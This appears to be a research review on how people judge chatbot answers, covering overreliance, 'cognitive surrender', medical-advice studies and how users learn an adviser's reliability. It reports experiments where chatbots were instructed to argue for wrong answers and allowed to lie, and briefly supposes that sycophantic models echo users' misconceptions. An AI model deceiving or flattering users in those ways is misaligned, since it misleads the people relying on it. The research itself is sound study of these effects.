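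The new beliefs were fairly easy to correct. After the conversations that promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that the chatbot had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 17.7 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation. Ordinary users who receive a persuasive false answer don't get such a correction unless they look for one.

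## What the user already knows and expects

Two people can read the same answer and disagree about whether to believe it, perhaps because one knows the subject and the other just expects computers to be right. Expectations affect this judgment first, because people have them before they read the answer.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists studied how people respond to computer advice well before current chatbots existed, and their best-known results seem to conflict. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes often avoided it afterwards, even when it was more accurate than the human alternative. They called this algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore described algorithm appreciation, in which participants gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather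 than from people.

The two findings are compatible, because the people who avoided the algorithm had just seen it fail. Trust that starts high and falls after visible errors would produce both results.

People seem to lean towards appreciating chatbots, at least in how they act. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people trick questions and an optional chatbot. Participants consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions and usually adopted its answer, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that people with no money at stake asked for a chatbot's answer on more than five out of six questions. They contrast this with older research on advice, in which people typically moved only about a third of the way from their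 own opinion towards an adviser's.

In a 2025 experiment by Li and Aral with a representative sample of Americans, participants said they trusted generative AI less than traditional search. References and links raised their trust, even when these were incorrect or invented. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) describe this result in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*. It supports the suspicion that links can make an answer more believable without backing it up.

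Averages also hide large differences between people. In one of Shaw and Nave's experiments, 315 participants used the chatbot for at least two questions, while 170 used it once or never. The frequent users had scored higher on a questionnaire about trust in AI.

Neither attitude helps a user tell right answers from wrong ones. For that, a user needs some idea of *which* questions a chatbot is likely to get wrong.

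### Inferring one ability from another

People often judge what a chatbot can do from a few answers they have already seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people do this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 pairs of estimates on questions from 79 kinds of test, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

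People did not revise their beliefs about the AI system for most pairs of questions chosen at random. Seeing it answer a question about a television sitcom correctly, for instance, should not change anyone's view of its arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained software to find pairs that would change people's minds. According to the resulting model of people's beliefs, people revise their view after 46% of wrong answers and 32% of right ones. Someone who sees an AI system answer a basic question about colour correctly will probably not change their view of its ability in chemistry, but they are more likely to do so if it gets the question wrong.

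Inferences that are reasonable about a person can fail for a language model. Llama-2 correctly answered a question about what the philosopher David Hume considered the basis of morality. People who saw this became more confident that it could say which was clearly wrong, stabbing someone in the heart or taking away a son's games because he had skipped school, but it got that question wrong.

Vafa and colleagues also point out that a more capable model can be less reliable in use, because what people ask depends on what they think it can do:

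accuracy in use = sum over all questions of (share of the user's questions × 1 if the model answers correctly, 0 if not)

In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who understands the first model's limits asks it only for arithmetic and always gets right answers. The same user sees the second model do multivariable calculus, assumes it can do all mathematics, and asks it all three kinds of question. If the questions are evenly divided, the second model gets a third of them wrong, even though it can do everything the first can.

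The researchers then looked for this effect in eight real models, using beliefs predicted by their software instead of asking people about the models. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best. When an error counted 99 times as much, it came last, but the eight scores ran only from 0.379 to 0.392, so its last place is weak evidence. It matters more that all the scores were low. With errors weighted so heavily, a score of 0.38 or 0.39 means that people would, on average, have given a model's *wrong* answers about a 60% chance of being right, whether the model was the weakest or the strongest of the eight.

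All eight models are now old, and the survey covered only what people infer from a single answer. Regular users may have learned to make better predictions since then.

### Errors on easy questions

A question's difficulty seems an obvious guide to whether a chatbot will get it wrong. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested this on 32 models from 2020 to 2023. The questions covered addition, anagrams, the locations of cities, science and practical tasks such as rearranging a schedule. They scored each question's difficulty by how likely people thought an average person was to fail it.

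The models made more errors on questions that people considered harder, so a user who is warier of hard questions is partly right. But the researchers found almost no level of difficulty at which a user could safely rely on the answers. No model in the LLaMA family reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might still fail when asked to "Add 3913 and 92", then succeed when the user typed the same sum with a plus sign.

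The newer models' failures were also harder to notice. Early models often produced text that didn't answer the question at all, which alerted the user. The newer models, trained to follow instructions, usually gave a plausible answer whether or not it was right.

In a second experiment, people judged whether the models' answers were correct. They often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they recognised as hard. They reliably caught errors only in easy sums and a fairly wide range of anagrams. Anagrams are an exception because checking that "quoting" uses the letters of "ngiotuq" is much easier than finding the word. Few factual questions are like this. For example, someone who doesn't know when a museum opened can't check the year by looking at it.

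The results about the models are now mostly out of date. The study left out models that reason at length or use tools, as current ones do. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected examples of similar faults in o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, but these models are also from 2024, and selected examples don't show how often the faults occurred. Some newer models, such as two of Google's Gemini 4 models, decline to answer much more often. A question's difficulty is still not a safe guide to reliability, since models that solve expert-level problems also get simple dates wrong. The results about people may hold up better, because they depend on how well a non-expert can check an answer, and a better model doesn't change that.

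### What specialists notice

A historian of Kingston can spot the wrong museum date because she can compare it with what she remembers. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 95% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a specialist answers 85% correctly without help. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on 18.5% of the questions. Those disagreements include 85% of the model's errors, so the specialist can find most of the errors by rechecking fewer than a fifth of the answers. A user who can only guess will disagree with the model half the time and catch half of its errors.

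In the same example, the model is right in 77% of the disagreements, so a specialist who always trusts their own judgement will reject far more right answers than wrong ones. Something like this seems to happen in medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it. In another, doctors who used a language model diagnosed cases only marginally better than doctors who didn't. In both studies, the AI did better alone than the doctors did with its help. The doctors could have matched it by adopting all its answers, so they must have rejected or overlooked some good advice.

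Such underreliance does more harm as models improve. According to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), the most capable models now rival or exceed doctors on demanding diagnostic tasks, so a doctor who disagrees with one is more likely to be mistaken than before. Expertise may also fade if people stop using it. Shaw and Nave cite endoscopy research in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to AI became worse at diagnosing without it.

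These studies don't directly compare specialists with lay users. A good test would give both groups the same mix of right and wrong answers and measure how well each group tells them apart (d′).

### The Oxford study of medical advice

Bean and colleagues tested how well lay users could get medical advice from a chatbot. They recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and gave each up to two cases, each describing a patient with a common problem such as gallstones or pneumonia. Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten cases, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

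The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

The researchers also gave the full descriptions directly to the models. The table compares how the models did alone with what they told participants.

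| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named a relevant condition to the participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Participants who used a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. Those without one had 1.76 times the odds of doing so, which implies that they succeeded almost half the time. Each group chose the right level of care in roughly 43% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing.

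Users missed out on good advice for two reasons, the first being that they often described their problem incompletely. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with a message that left out necessary information, though in seven of these the user added details later. Some people asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model could usefully answer.

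The second problem was that participants were barely better than chance at telling the models' good suggestions from the bad ones. The models named 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were correct, so someone picking at random would have been right 34% of the time. Participants listed 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were correct.

The models also made errors that users could hardly have foreseen. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A few participants did handle errors well. Some steered the conversation away from a mistake, and one held back a symptom and used it later to test the model's suggestions.

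A specialist would have known which symptoms to mention. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) explains that doctors normally get this information by taking a patient's history. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and history alone matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A chatbot could take a history too, and better questions might prevent many of the losses at the first point. They wouldn't necessarily help people choose among the suggestions, and in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, clarifying questions made people check the answers less.

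The data come from August to October 2024, and all three models are well behind current ones. Better models would presumably make fewer errors and fewer wrong suggestions, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether users would benefit. The results suggest that test scores are a poor way to find out. The models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the participants using them succeeded on the matching case. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing a patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its results did not predict which cases real people would find hard.

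People who are actually ill may also behave differently from participants who have just read about the symptoms. They know their own symptoms better, but they may be frightened or in a hurry.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Users who can't judge an answer can at least decline to commit themselves. Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether access to a chatbot makes people less willing to do this. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films:

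- the animal on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*
- Agatha's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*
- the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*
- the vehicle that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*
- the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*
- Asenath's pet in *Joseph: King of Dreams*

The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. Participants did not know which model it was. They could type "I don't know" or leave any question blank.

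In the first experiment, participants could put each question to the live model, which failed to respond about 10% of the time. The second experiment removed this problem by showing one of three wrong answers saved from the first. The third added payment for some participants, who earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. All participants in the third also reported how confident they were. For the fourth, the researchers dropped the confidence question, in case it had encouraged guessing, and reminded participants of the payment rule at every question. In the fifth, the chatbot's answer appeared automatically, much as AI summaries now do in search results.

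| Experiment | Declined, no chatbot | Declined, with chatbot | Right, no chatbot | Right, with chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (314 people) | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 2 (310 people) | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 3 (812 people), unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 4 (843 people), unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 5 (853 people), unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
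| 5, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The effect appeared in every experiment, whether or not people asked for the answer. Almost everyone with access to the chatbot stopped declining to answer, and far fewer of their answers were right.

In the third experiment, unpaid participants with a chatbot were more confident but less accurate than those without one. Those without it rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average and got 28% of the questions right, so as a group they judged their accuracy well. Those with it rated their confidence at 76 and got 10% right. They were rating their own final answers, but the extra confidence presumably came from the chatbot.

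Prior knowledge did surprisingly little to protect participants from the chatbot's errors. Those with access to the chatbot got about a third as many questions right as those without. If they had used it only when they had no answer of their own, they would have got at least as many right. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that participants gave up answers they knew, or could have worked out, for a confident wrong suggestion.

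Some of those lost answers were probably guesses, because the marking was generous. For the turtle, the researchers accepted green, brown or blue, and for Monica's vehicle they accepted "a car". A person who has never seen *Momo* may well guess that a turtle is green. Others may have looked the answers up, but the experiments didn't record whether people used other sources. The chatbot may therefore have replaced sensible guesses and searches as well as memories.

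Newer models answered most of these questions correctly when the researchers tried them in July 2026, but GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on Monica's vehicle, a blue 2008 Toyota Aygo. If participants had used one of these models, accepting its answers just as readily would have raised their scores. Like other experiments that use mostly wrong advice, this one therefore shows how people respond to a bad answer, not how often chatbots mislead them. Marcoccia and colleagues add that they don't know whether people would decline so rarely if the chatbot were usually right.

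### Payment for accuracy

Payment helped a little. Participants in the third and fourth experiments asked for the chatbot's answer less often when money was at stake (4.93 times instead of 5.44, and 4.53 instead of 5.27). Those with access to the chatbot got 5 to 7 percentage points more of the questions right. In the last two experiments, they also declined about 6 percentage points more often.

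Paid participants with a chatbot still declined to answer far too rarely. Under the payment rule, answering was worthwhile only if the answer was more likely right than wrong. On average, these participants would have lost 36 to 39 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 to 8 cents for those without a chatbot. Typing "I don't know" six times would have lost them nothing. But these are small sums, and people might be more careful with more at stake.

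Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people decline more often, and that access to a chatbot would weaken this effect. They found no sign of that weakening in any of the three experiments with payment.

Shaw and Nave found a larger improvement, but they combined payment with feedback. They used an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an obvious answer that is wrong. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. The obvious answer is ten cents, but the right answer is five. Hidden instructions made the chatbot, GPT-4o, give either the right answer or the obvious wrong one, with a short explanation.

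The table covers only questions for which participants consulted the chatbot, and its last column converts the results to d′.

| Experiment | Right answers adopted | Wrong answers adopted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 80% | 0.6 |
| 2, no time limit | 80% | 75% | 0.2 |
| 2, 30 seconds per question | 67% | 72% | −0.1 |
| 3, no payment or feedback | 88% | 80% | 0.3 |
| 3, payment and feedback | 92% | 58% | 1.2 |

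In the last condition, participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. They became much better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, rather than simply more suspicious of all its answers.

Feedback may explain some of the difference from the film experiments, but so may the type of question, since motivation seems to help most when users can work out the answer themselves. People can solve a trick question by thinking harder. Even without the chatbot, accuracy was 64% with payment and feedback, compared with 42% without them. Thinking harder doesn't help someone name the colour of a turtle in a film they haven't seen, and payment alone made no difference to unaided accuracy in the last two film experiments.

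Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of AI answers "cognitive surrender". In their first experiment, a laboratory study of 359 people, participants without a chatbot got 46% of the questions right. Those with access to one got 71% right when the chatbot was right and 32% when it was wrong, including questions for which they didn't consult it. They were also more confident, at 77% compared with 65%.

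The term "surrender" suggests that people stopped thinking, but the experiments can't establish that. Shaw and Nave count every adopted wrong answer as surrender, but some participants may have considered the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing. Others would have made the same mistake on their own, since the chatbot's wrong answer was the one that comes to mind most easily. The drop in scores from 46% to 32% is therefore a better measure of the chatbot's influence than the 80% of its wrong answers that people adopted. People with access to the chatbot scored about 51% on average, slightly better than people without it, even though it was wrong half the time.

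In the first experiment, participants who scored higher on a short intelligence test adopted fewer of the chatbot's wrong answers, and those who trusted AI more adopted more. A combined analysis of all three experiments, with 1,372 people, showed the same pattern. In that analysis, people who enjoy effortful thinking were also less affected by whether the chatbot was right.

### Watching the video or asking about it

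The film and puzzle experiments relied on what participants already knew, but Møller and colleagues let people acquire the knowledge during the experiment. Their 917 participants answered three rounds of three questions about short online videos on a robbery at the Louvre, the Olympic Games and the loss of the *Titan* submersible. Some had only the videos, and others could also ask an assistant that ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For one group, the assistant worked normally for two rounds and then gave plausible false answers in the third.

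The researchers recorded whether each person had watched the part of the video that contained the answer. The table shows how access to the assistant changed people's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with having only the videos.

| | Had watched the relevant part | Had not watched it |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant worked normally | +3 to +7 | +27 to +35 |
| Assistant gave false answers | −5 to −9 | −29 to −32 |

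People who had seen the answer for themselves in the video lost little accuracy when the assistant misled them. Those who hadn't seen it got only about 20% of the questions right. Participants chose whether to watch, so part of this difference may reflect the kind of person who watches the video. Still, it fits the idea that users need some independent knowledge of the answer to catch an error.

Participants who weren't going to watch the video anyway could gain about as much as they could lose, so asking the assistant was worthwhile if it was right more than about half the time. Gemini normally did much better than that on these questions. Participants also worked about 10% faster with the assistant on short videos and 25% faster on long ones. Relying on it was reasonable, but this failed when the assistant changed without warning. Møller and colleagues stress that the two reliable rounds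 had built trust, so their results don't show how people would treat an assistant that gave false answers from the start.

A minority did become suspicious. When the assistant gave false answers, the share of answers for which people asked it and then checked the video rose from 7.9% to 15.7% for short videos and from 9.9% to 13.8% for long ones. But average confidence stayed around 4.5 out of 5 whether people had a helpful assistant, a deceptive one or none. People who hadn't watched the relevant part were only slightly less confident, so most of those who took a false answer from the assistant felt nearly as sure as those who had seen the right answer on screen.

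## Learning from experience, with and without feedback

Someone who uses the same chatbot every day sees hundreds of its answers, but learning how far to trust it depends partly on finding out which answers were right. Shaw and Nave's participants became much better at rejecting wrong answers when they received feedback and were also paid for accuracy, so the improvement may not be due to feedback alone.

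### Judging an adviser without knowing the right answers

People can easily judge an adviser when they get ground-truth feedback, that is, when they learn the correct answer after making a decision, because they can count the adviser's errors. Without this feedback, they have to rely on indirect signs.

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, studied how advisers gain a reputation. They had people guess the years of historical events, such as the signing of the US Constitution, with help from an adviser who gave a best guess and a range of possible years. Participants learned to give more weight to better advisers even when nobody told them the correct years.

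*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) summarises Yaniv and Kleinberger's three suggestions for how people judged how much an adviser knew. A very wide range, such as 1100 to 2020, shows that the adviser has little idea. A guess of 1450 for the US constitution is obviously bad. A good guess, such as 1778, may jog the participant's own memory and so confirm that the adviser knows something. A chatbot that says the Marley museum opened in 1987 gives none of these clues to a user who doesn't know the date.

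People can also notice how often an adviser agrees with them. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, explain why this is informative. On questions with two possible answers, if the user and the adviser make their mistakes independently:

rate of agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

where a is how often the user is right and b is how often the adviser is right. A user who is right 70% of the time will agree with an adviser who is right 80% of the time on 62% of questions, and with one who is right 60% of the time on 54%. The better adviser agrees more often, but the gap is small. It grows if the user pays most attention to the answers they feel sure of. If 95% of those are right, the two advisers will agree with them 77% and 59% of the time. For a user who is only guessing, both figures are 50%, and agreement reveals nothing.

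Pescetelli and Yeung tested whether people use this method. In their first experiment, 46 people judged which of two briefly displayed boxes contained more dots and said how sure they were. They then heard from one of four computer-generated advisers and could change their answer. Two of the advisers were right 80% of the time and the other two 60%. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half heard no tone.

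Both groups learned to follow the more accurate advisers more. The experiment found no difference between the groups, but with only 23 people in each, it could easily have missed one. Participants also had plenty of opportunity to learn, since they met each adviser about 100 times.

### Advisers who share the user's mistakes

Agreement becomes misleading when the adviser tends to make the same mistakes as the user. In a second experiment with the same task, Pescetelli and Yeung varied accuracy and agreement separately. One adviser was right 80% of the time but agreed with the participant only 60% of the time, while another was right 60% of the time but agreed 80% of the time. Participants without feedback rated the agreeable advisers as more competent, and their ratings did not detectably distinguish accurate advisers from inaccurate ones. Accurate advisers still influenced their decisions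 somewhat more. Participants with feedback mainly favoured accuracy but also gave some credit for agreement.

The third experiment had three advisers who were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall. One agreed more when participants felt sure, another agreed more when they felt unsure, and the third agreed equally often either way. Without feedback, participants rated the first adviser highest. With feedback, they rated the first lowest and the second highest. The second adviser was more useful because its advice repeated less of what participants already believed.

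A language model learns from what people write, so it may repeat some of its users' misconceptions, and a sycophantic model may agree with others that they express in conversation. Users who judge its reliability by whether it agrees with them would then overrate it on the subjects where they most need correcting.

### Five conversations with an AI adviser

A chatbot can defend a wrong answer at length, but tasks involving dots and dates leave little room for argument. Jones and colleagues therefore studied what people learn about an adviser through conversation.

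In the first experiment, 123 undergraduates answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water (it goes down). On average, participants answered 49% of the questions correctly, no better than guessing.

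Each participant then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes per question. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for a particular answer and allowed it to lie. Their instructions to participants described it only as "an advisor" who "may not always be correct". After each conversation, participants answered the question again and then saw the correct answer.

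Over the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time with some participants, half the time with others, and never with the rest. The fifth conversation tested what participants had learned from this track record. In it, the adviser always argued against their first answer to a question they had felt unsure about, whether or not that answer was right.

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 other undergraduates, who never saw the correct answers. The table shows how often participants adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

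| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Never right | 61% | 89% |

People who received feedback trusted the adviser that was always right more than the one that was never right. Without feedback, the adviser's accuracy had no detectable effect on trust, although Jones and colleagues had predicted that it would.

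Even with feedback, 61% of participants followed the adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row. That is a high rate, since each question had only two possible answers and the best response would have been to choose the opposite of whatever it recommended. Participants knew the adviser was unreliable, rating their likelihood of following its advice in real life at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the always-right adviser. They may have followed it because they had no better idea of the answer.

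### How often people would have switched anyway

Some participants would have changed their answer without any persuasion, because they had only guessed the first time. Jones and colleagues estimate how often this would happen from the participant's confidence, c, on a scale where 0 means entirely unsure and 1 means certain:

chance of switching = (1 − c) ÷ 2

If we assume that people who are certain of their first answer never switch and people who are guessing switch half the time, we can estimate how many would switch without advice. Participants' confidence in their first answer to the fifth question averaged 21%, which gives a baseline of about 40%. The 61% switching rate with the never-right adviser is about 21 points above this baseline, and the 89% rate in the experiment without feedback is far above it. The baseline was not measured directly, because no group answered the same question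 twice without advice.

### Talking people out of a right answer

Two features of these experiments leave some doubt about the result without feedback. Jones and colleagues ran the two experiments at different times, so the participants may have differed. And when people follow every adviser about 90% of the time, a good record can't increase that figure much.

The third experiment addressed both problems. The researchers randomly assigned its 420 undergraduates to receive feedback or not, and for the fifth conversation they chose the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Half of the participants had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint from "the LLM Assistant" stating which answer was correct, without reasons.

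| Adviser's record | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, without feedback | Hint, with feedback | Hint, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Never right | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

By the formula above, only about 3% of these participants would have switched by chance. The never-right adviser persuaded 48% of those without feedback to give up a correct answer they had felt almost certain about. The difference between 48% and 38% could easily be due to chance, so the experiment is not evidence that a bad record makes an adviser more persuasive. The results are also compatible with a modest benefit from a good record, but not with one as large as the benefit with feedback.

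Conversation persuaded people more often than hints did (42% against 17% overall). With feedback, a good record raised adoption of the adviser's answer by more percentage points in conversation than with hints, but people rarely followed hints to begin with. A good record multiplied the odds of adoption by roughly eight in conversation and five with hints, and the experiment did not detect a difference between these effects. Participants may therefore have treated the adviser's choice as a signal that had worked before, without developing any special rapport with the adviser.

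Feedback did not help everyone here. Among people whose adviser had always been right before, 67% of those with feedback adopted its first wrong answer, compared with 38% of those without. They had correctly learned that the adviser was reliable, which made them more likely to accept its error. Feedback on past answers improves a user's estimate of how often a system is right, but it doesn't necessarily help them recognise the next error.

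### AI advisers and human advisers

For the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited adults online and analysed the decisions of 263 of them. Some talked to GPT-5 and others to another participant, who was given the same instructions as GPT-5 to argue for an assigned answer. All 263 received feedback, and their adviser had been right in either all or half of the first four conversations.

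Across all five conversations, including those in which the adviser supported the participant's original answer, participants ended up with the AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. When the adviser disagreed in the first conversation, before it had a track record, the figures were 83% for the AI and 50% for the human.

The adviser's record also affected participants' choices more when the adviser was an AI. In the fifth conversation, participants adopted the AI's answer 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% of the time if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

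Participants found the AI persuasive even though 94% of those it advised recognised it as an AI. Its messages were typically about four times as long as the human advisers', which may have revealed that it was an AI. Of the participants with a human adviser, 53% thought they were talking to an AI, but this belief made no detectable difference to how often they followed the advice.

Jones and colleagues offer a simple explanation for why a good record helped the AI and not the humans, which is that the human advisers often couldn't explain why their answer was right. Even when arguing for a correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One defended a correct answer by claiming that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". *Reliable sources*, a summary of research by Trudel and colleagues, suggests that people form more stable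 opinions about a source when they think it is human, possibly because they expect humans to be more consistent. That would make a human adviser's latest results matter less, but it fits this experiment poorly, since about half of the people with human advisers thought they had an AI.

The human advisers were ordinary members of the public, many of whom had to defend an answer they did not believe. A physics teacher might have done much better. The experiment compares an AI adviser with a random stranger rather than with someone people would choose to ask.

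### When true claims are more persuasive

Participants were more willing to believe some things than others. The following table combines conversations, from all four experiments, in which the adviser disagreed with the participant and the participant could not tell from its record whether it was right this time. The last column converts the figures to d′.

| Conversations | Right answers adopted | Wrong answers adopted | d′ |
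|---|---|---|---|
| AI adviser, first conversation | 82% | 60% | 0.7 |
| AI adviser, fifth conversation | 81% | 78% | 0.1 |
| Human adviser, first conversation | 51% | 43% | 0.2 |
| Human adviser, fifth conversation | 65% | 33% | 0.8 |

The AI adviser's true claims had a clear advantage in first conversations but almost none in fifth ones, probably because the questions differed and not because people became less careful. Participants felt sure about the questions in their first conversations but unsure about many of those in their fifth. Jones and colleagues estimate that the advantage was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their first answer and 17 points for those who were 90% confident.

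Nearly all of this advantage came from people who were right to begin with. The more confident they were, the harder they were to persuade, while people who were confidently wrong were persuaded almost as easily as those who were less sure. Confident right answers were presumably based on more knowledge. Confidence was still a poor guide to accuracy on these questions, since 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

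True claims had no such advantage in one-line hints, so people seem to have needed the conversation to find the weak points in a false claim. Some false claims were also hard for the AI to defend. One question described a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and asked when the jar was half full. When the researchers assigned the AI to argue for day 5 instead of the correct answer, day 9, it conceded 54% of the time. Across all questions, it conceded in 8% of conversations where it defended a wrong answer, and in only one of 1,467 where it defended a right one. Excluding the concessions makes the overall advantage of true claims slightly smaller and no longer statistically significant, though its link with confidence remains.

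Willingness to think hard seems to have helped people more than expertise did. Participants who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, but those who reported more study of physics, logic or probability were not. Few participants were experts, however, since only 3% of their ratings of how much they had studied these subjects were at the highest level.

### Noticing errors without losing trust

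In the experiments without feedback, people often resisted the never-right adviser during the first four conversations. In the second experiment, they adopted its answer in 53% of disagreements, compared with 83% for the always-right adviser. Afterwards, they also had some sense of the adviser's quality, rating how often it had said incorrect things at 3.0 out of 7 for the always-right adviser and 4.0 for the other two. Yet in the fifth conversation they followed all three equally.

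Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. The experiment's design may also have made that conclusion unusually hard to reach. The researchers chose the first four questions so that each participant had confidently answered two correctly and two incorrectly. An always-right adviser and a never-right adviser would therefore each agree with two of these answers and disagree with the other two. In Pescetelli and Yeung's formula, a was exactly 50%, so the rate of agreement gave no information about the adviser.

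This may explain why Pescetelli and Yeung's participants learned without feedback and these participants did not. It also suggests that people could learn more about a chatbot by asking it about subjects they know well, where most of their own confident answers are right. The historian of Kingston would learn something about the chatbot from the wrong museum date, but little about its knowledge of medicine.

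Trust generally started high and fell when people saw errors. Without feedback, people followed the AI about as often in the last conversation as in the first. With feedback, the share of participants' decisions that followed the half-right adviser in the first experiment fell from 77% to 54% over the first four conversations, counting only those in which it disagreed with the participant. The share for the always-right adviser rose from 80% to 95%, so trust could also grow a little. This pattern fits earlier research on algorithm aversion.

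### How far these results apply to everyday use

The advisers in these experiments were much more extreme than real chatbots. A system that is right 90% of the time answers four questions in a row correctly about 66% of the time, and one that is right 80% of the time does so about 41% of the time. Even a user who learned the correct answer after every question would need far more than five conversations to tell the two systems apart.

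The researchers also told the AI which answer to defend. A chatbot that gets a date wrong in ordinary use is giving its own best answer, so it may be less likely to give in or contradict itself, but it usually isn't trying to change the user's mind. Participants earned nothing for being right, three of the four experiments used students from one university, and all five conversations took place in a single session. People who use a chatbot for months may notice patterns that these participants had no time to see.

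But everyday use often provides less feedback than the first experiment did. Jones and colleagues give several reasons:

- People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know, so they are badly placed to notice errors.
- The results of financial, dietary or career advice may take months or years to appear.
- Many outcomes have several causes. Someone who doesn't get a job can't tell whether the chatbot's advice on the application was to blame.
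- Some historical, personal and political questions never get a definite answer.

Other tasks give quick feedback. A programmer who runs a chatbot's code soon finds out whether it crashes, and a cook who follows its recipe finds out whether the cake rises. Users may learn fairly well how reliable a chatbot is for some tasks while learning almost nothing about its reliability for the rest. These experiments tested only perfect feedback and no feedback, but real feedback can also be partial or come from a doubtful source.

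### Good advice that people don't use

Feedback doesn't guarantee that people will use good advice. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and said how confident they were. They then saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence before making a final decision. Participants saw the correct direction after every trial and earned more money for accurate answers.

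Each participant worked with seven advisers, completing 54 trials with each. One adviser was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant and another was 20 points less accurate. One was more confident than the participant and another was less confident. Two differed in how well their confidence matched their accuracy. The seventh had the same accuracy and confidence as the participant.

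Zonca and colleagues measured how far each participant moved from their own answer towards the adviser's, and compared this with the best possible decision. A statistical model calculated that decision from both answers, both confidence ratings and evidence from previous trials about the participant and the adviser. Participants adapted to the different advisers, and the advice generally made them more accurate. But they gained much less than they could have, especially from the best advisers.

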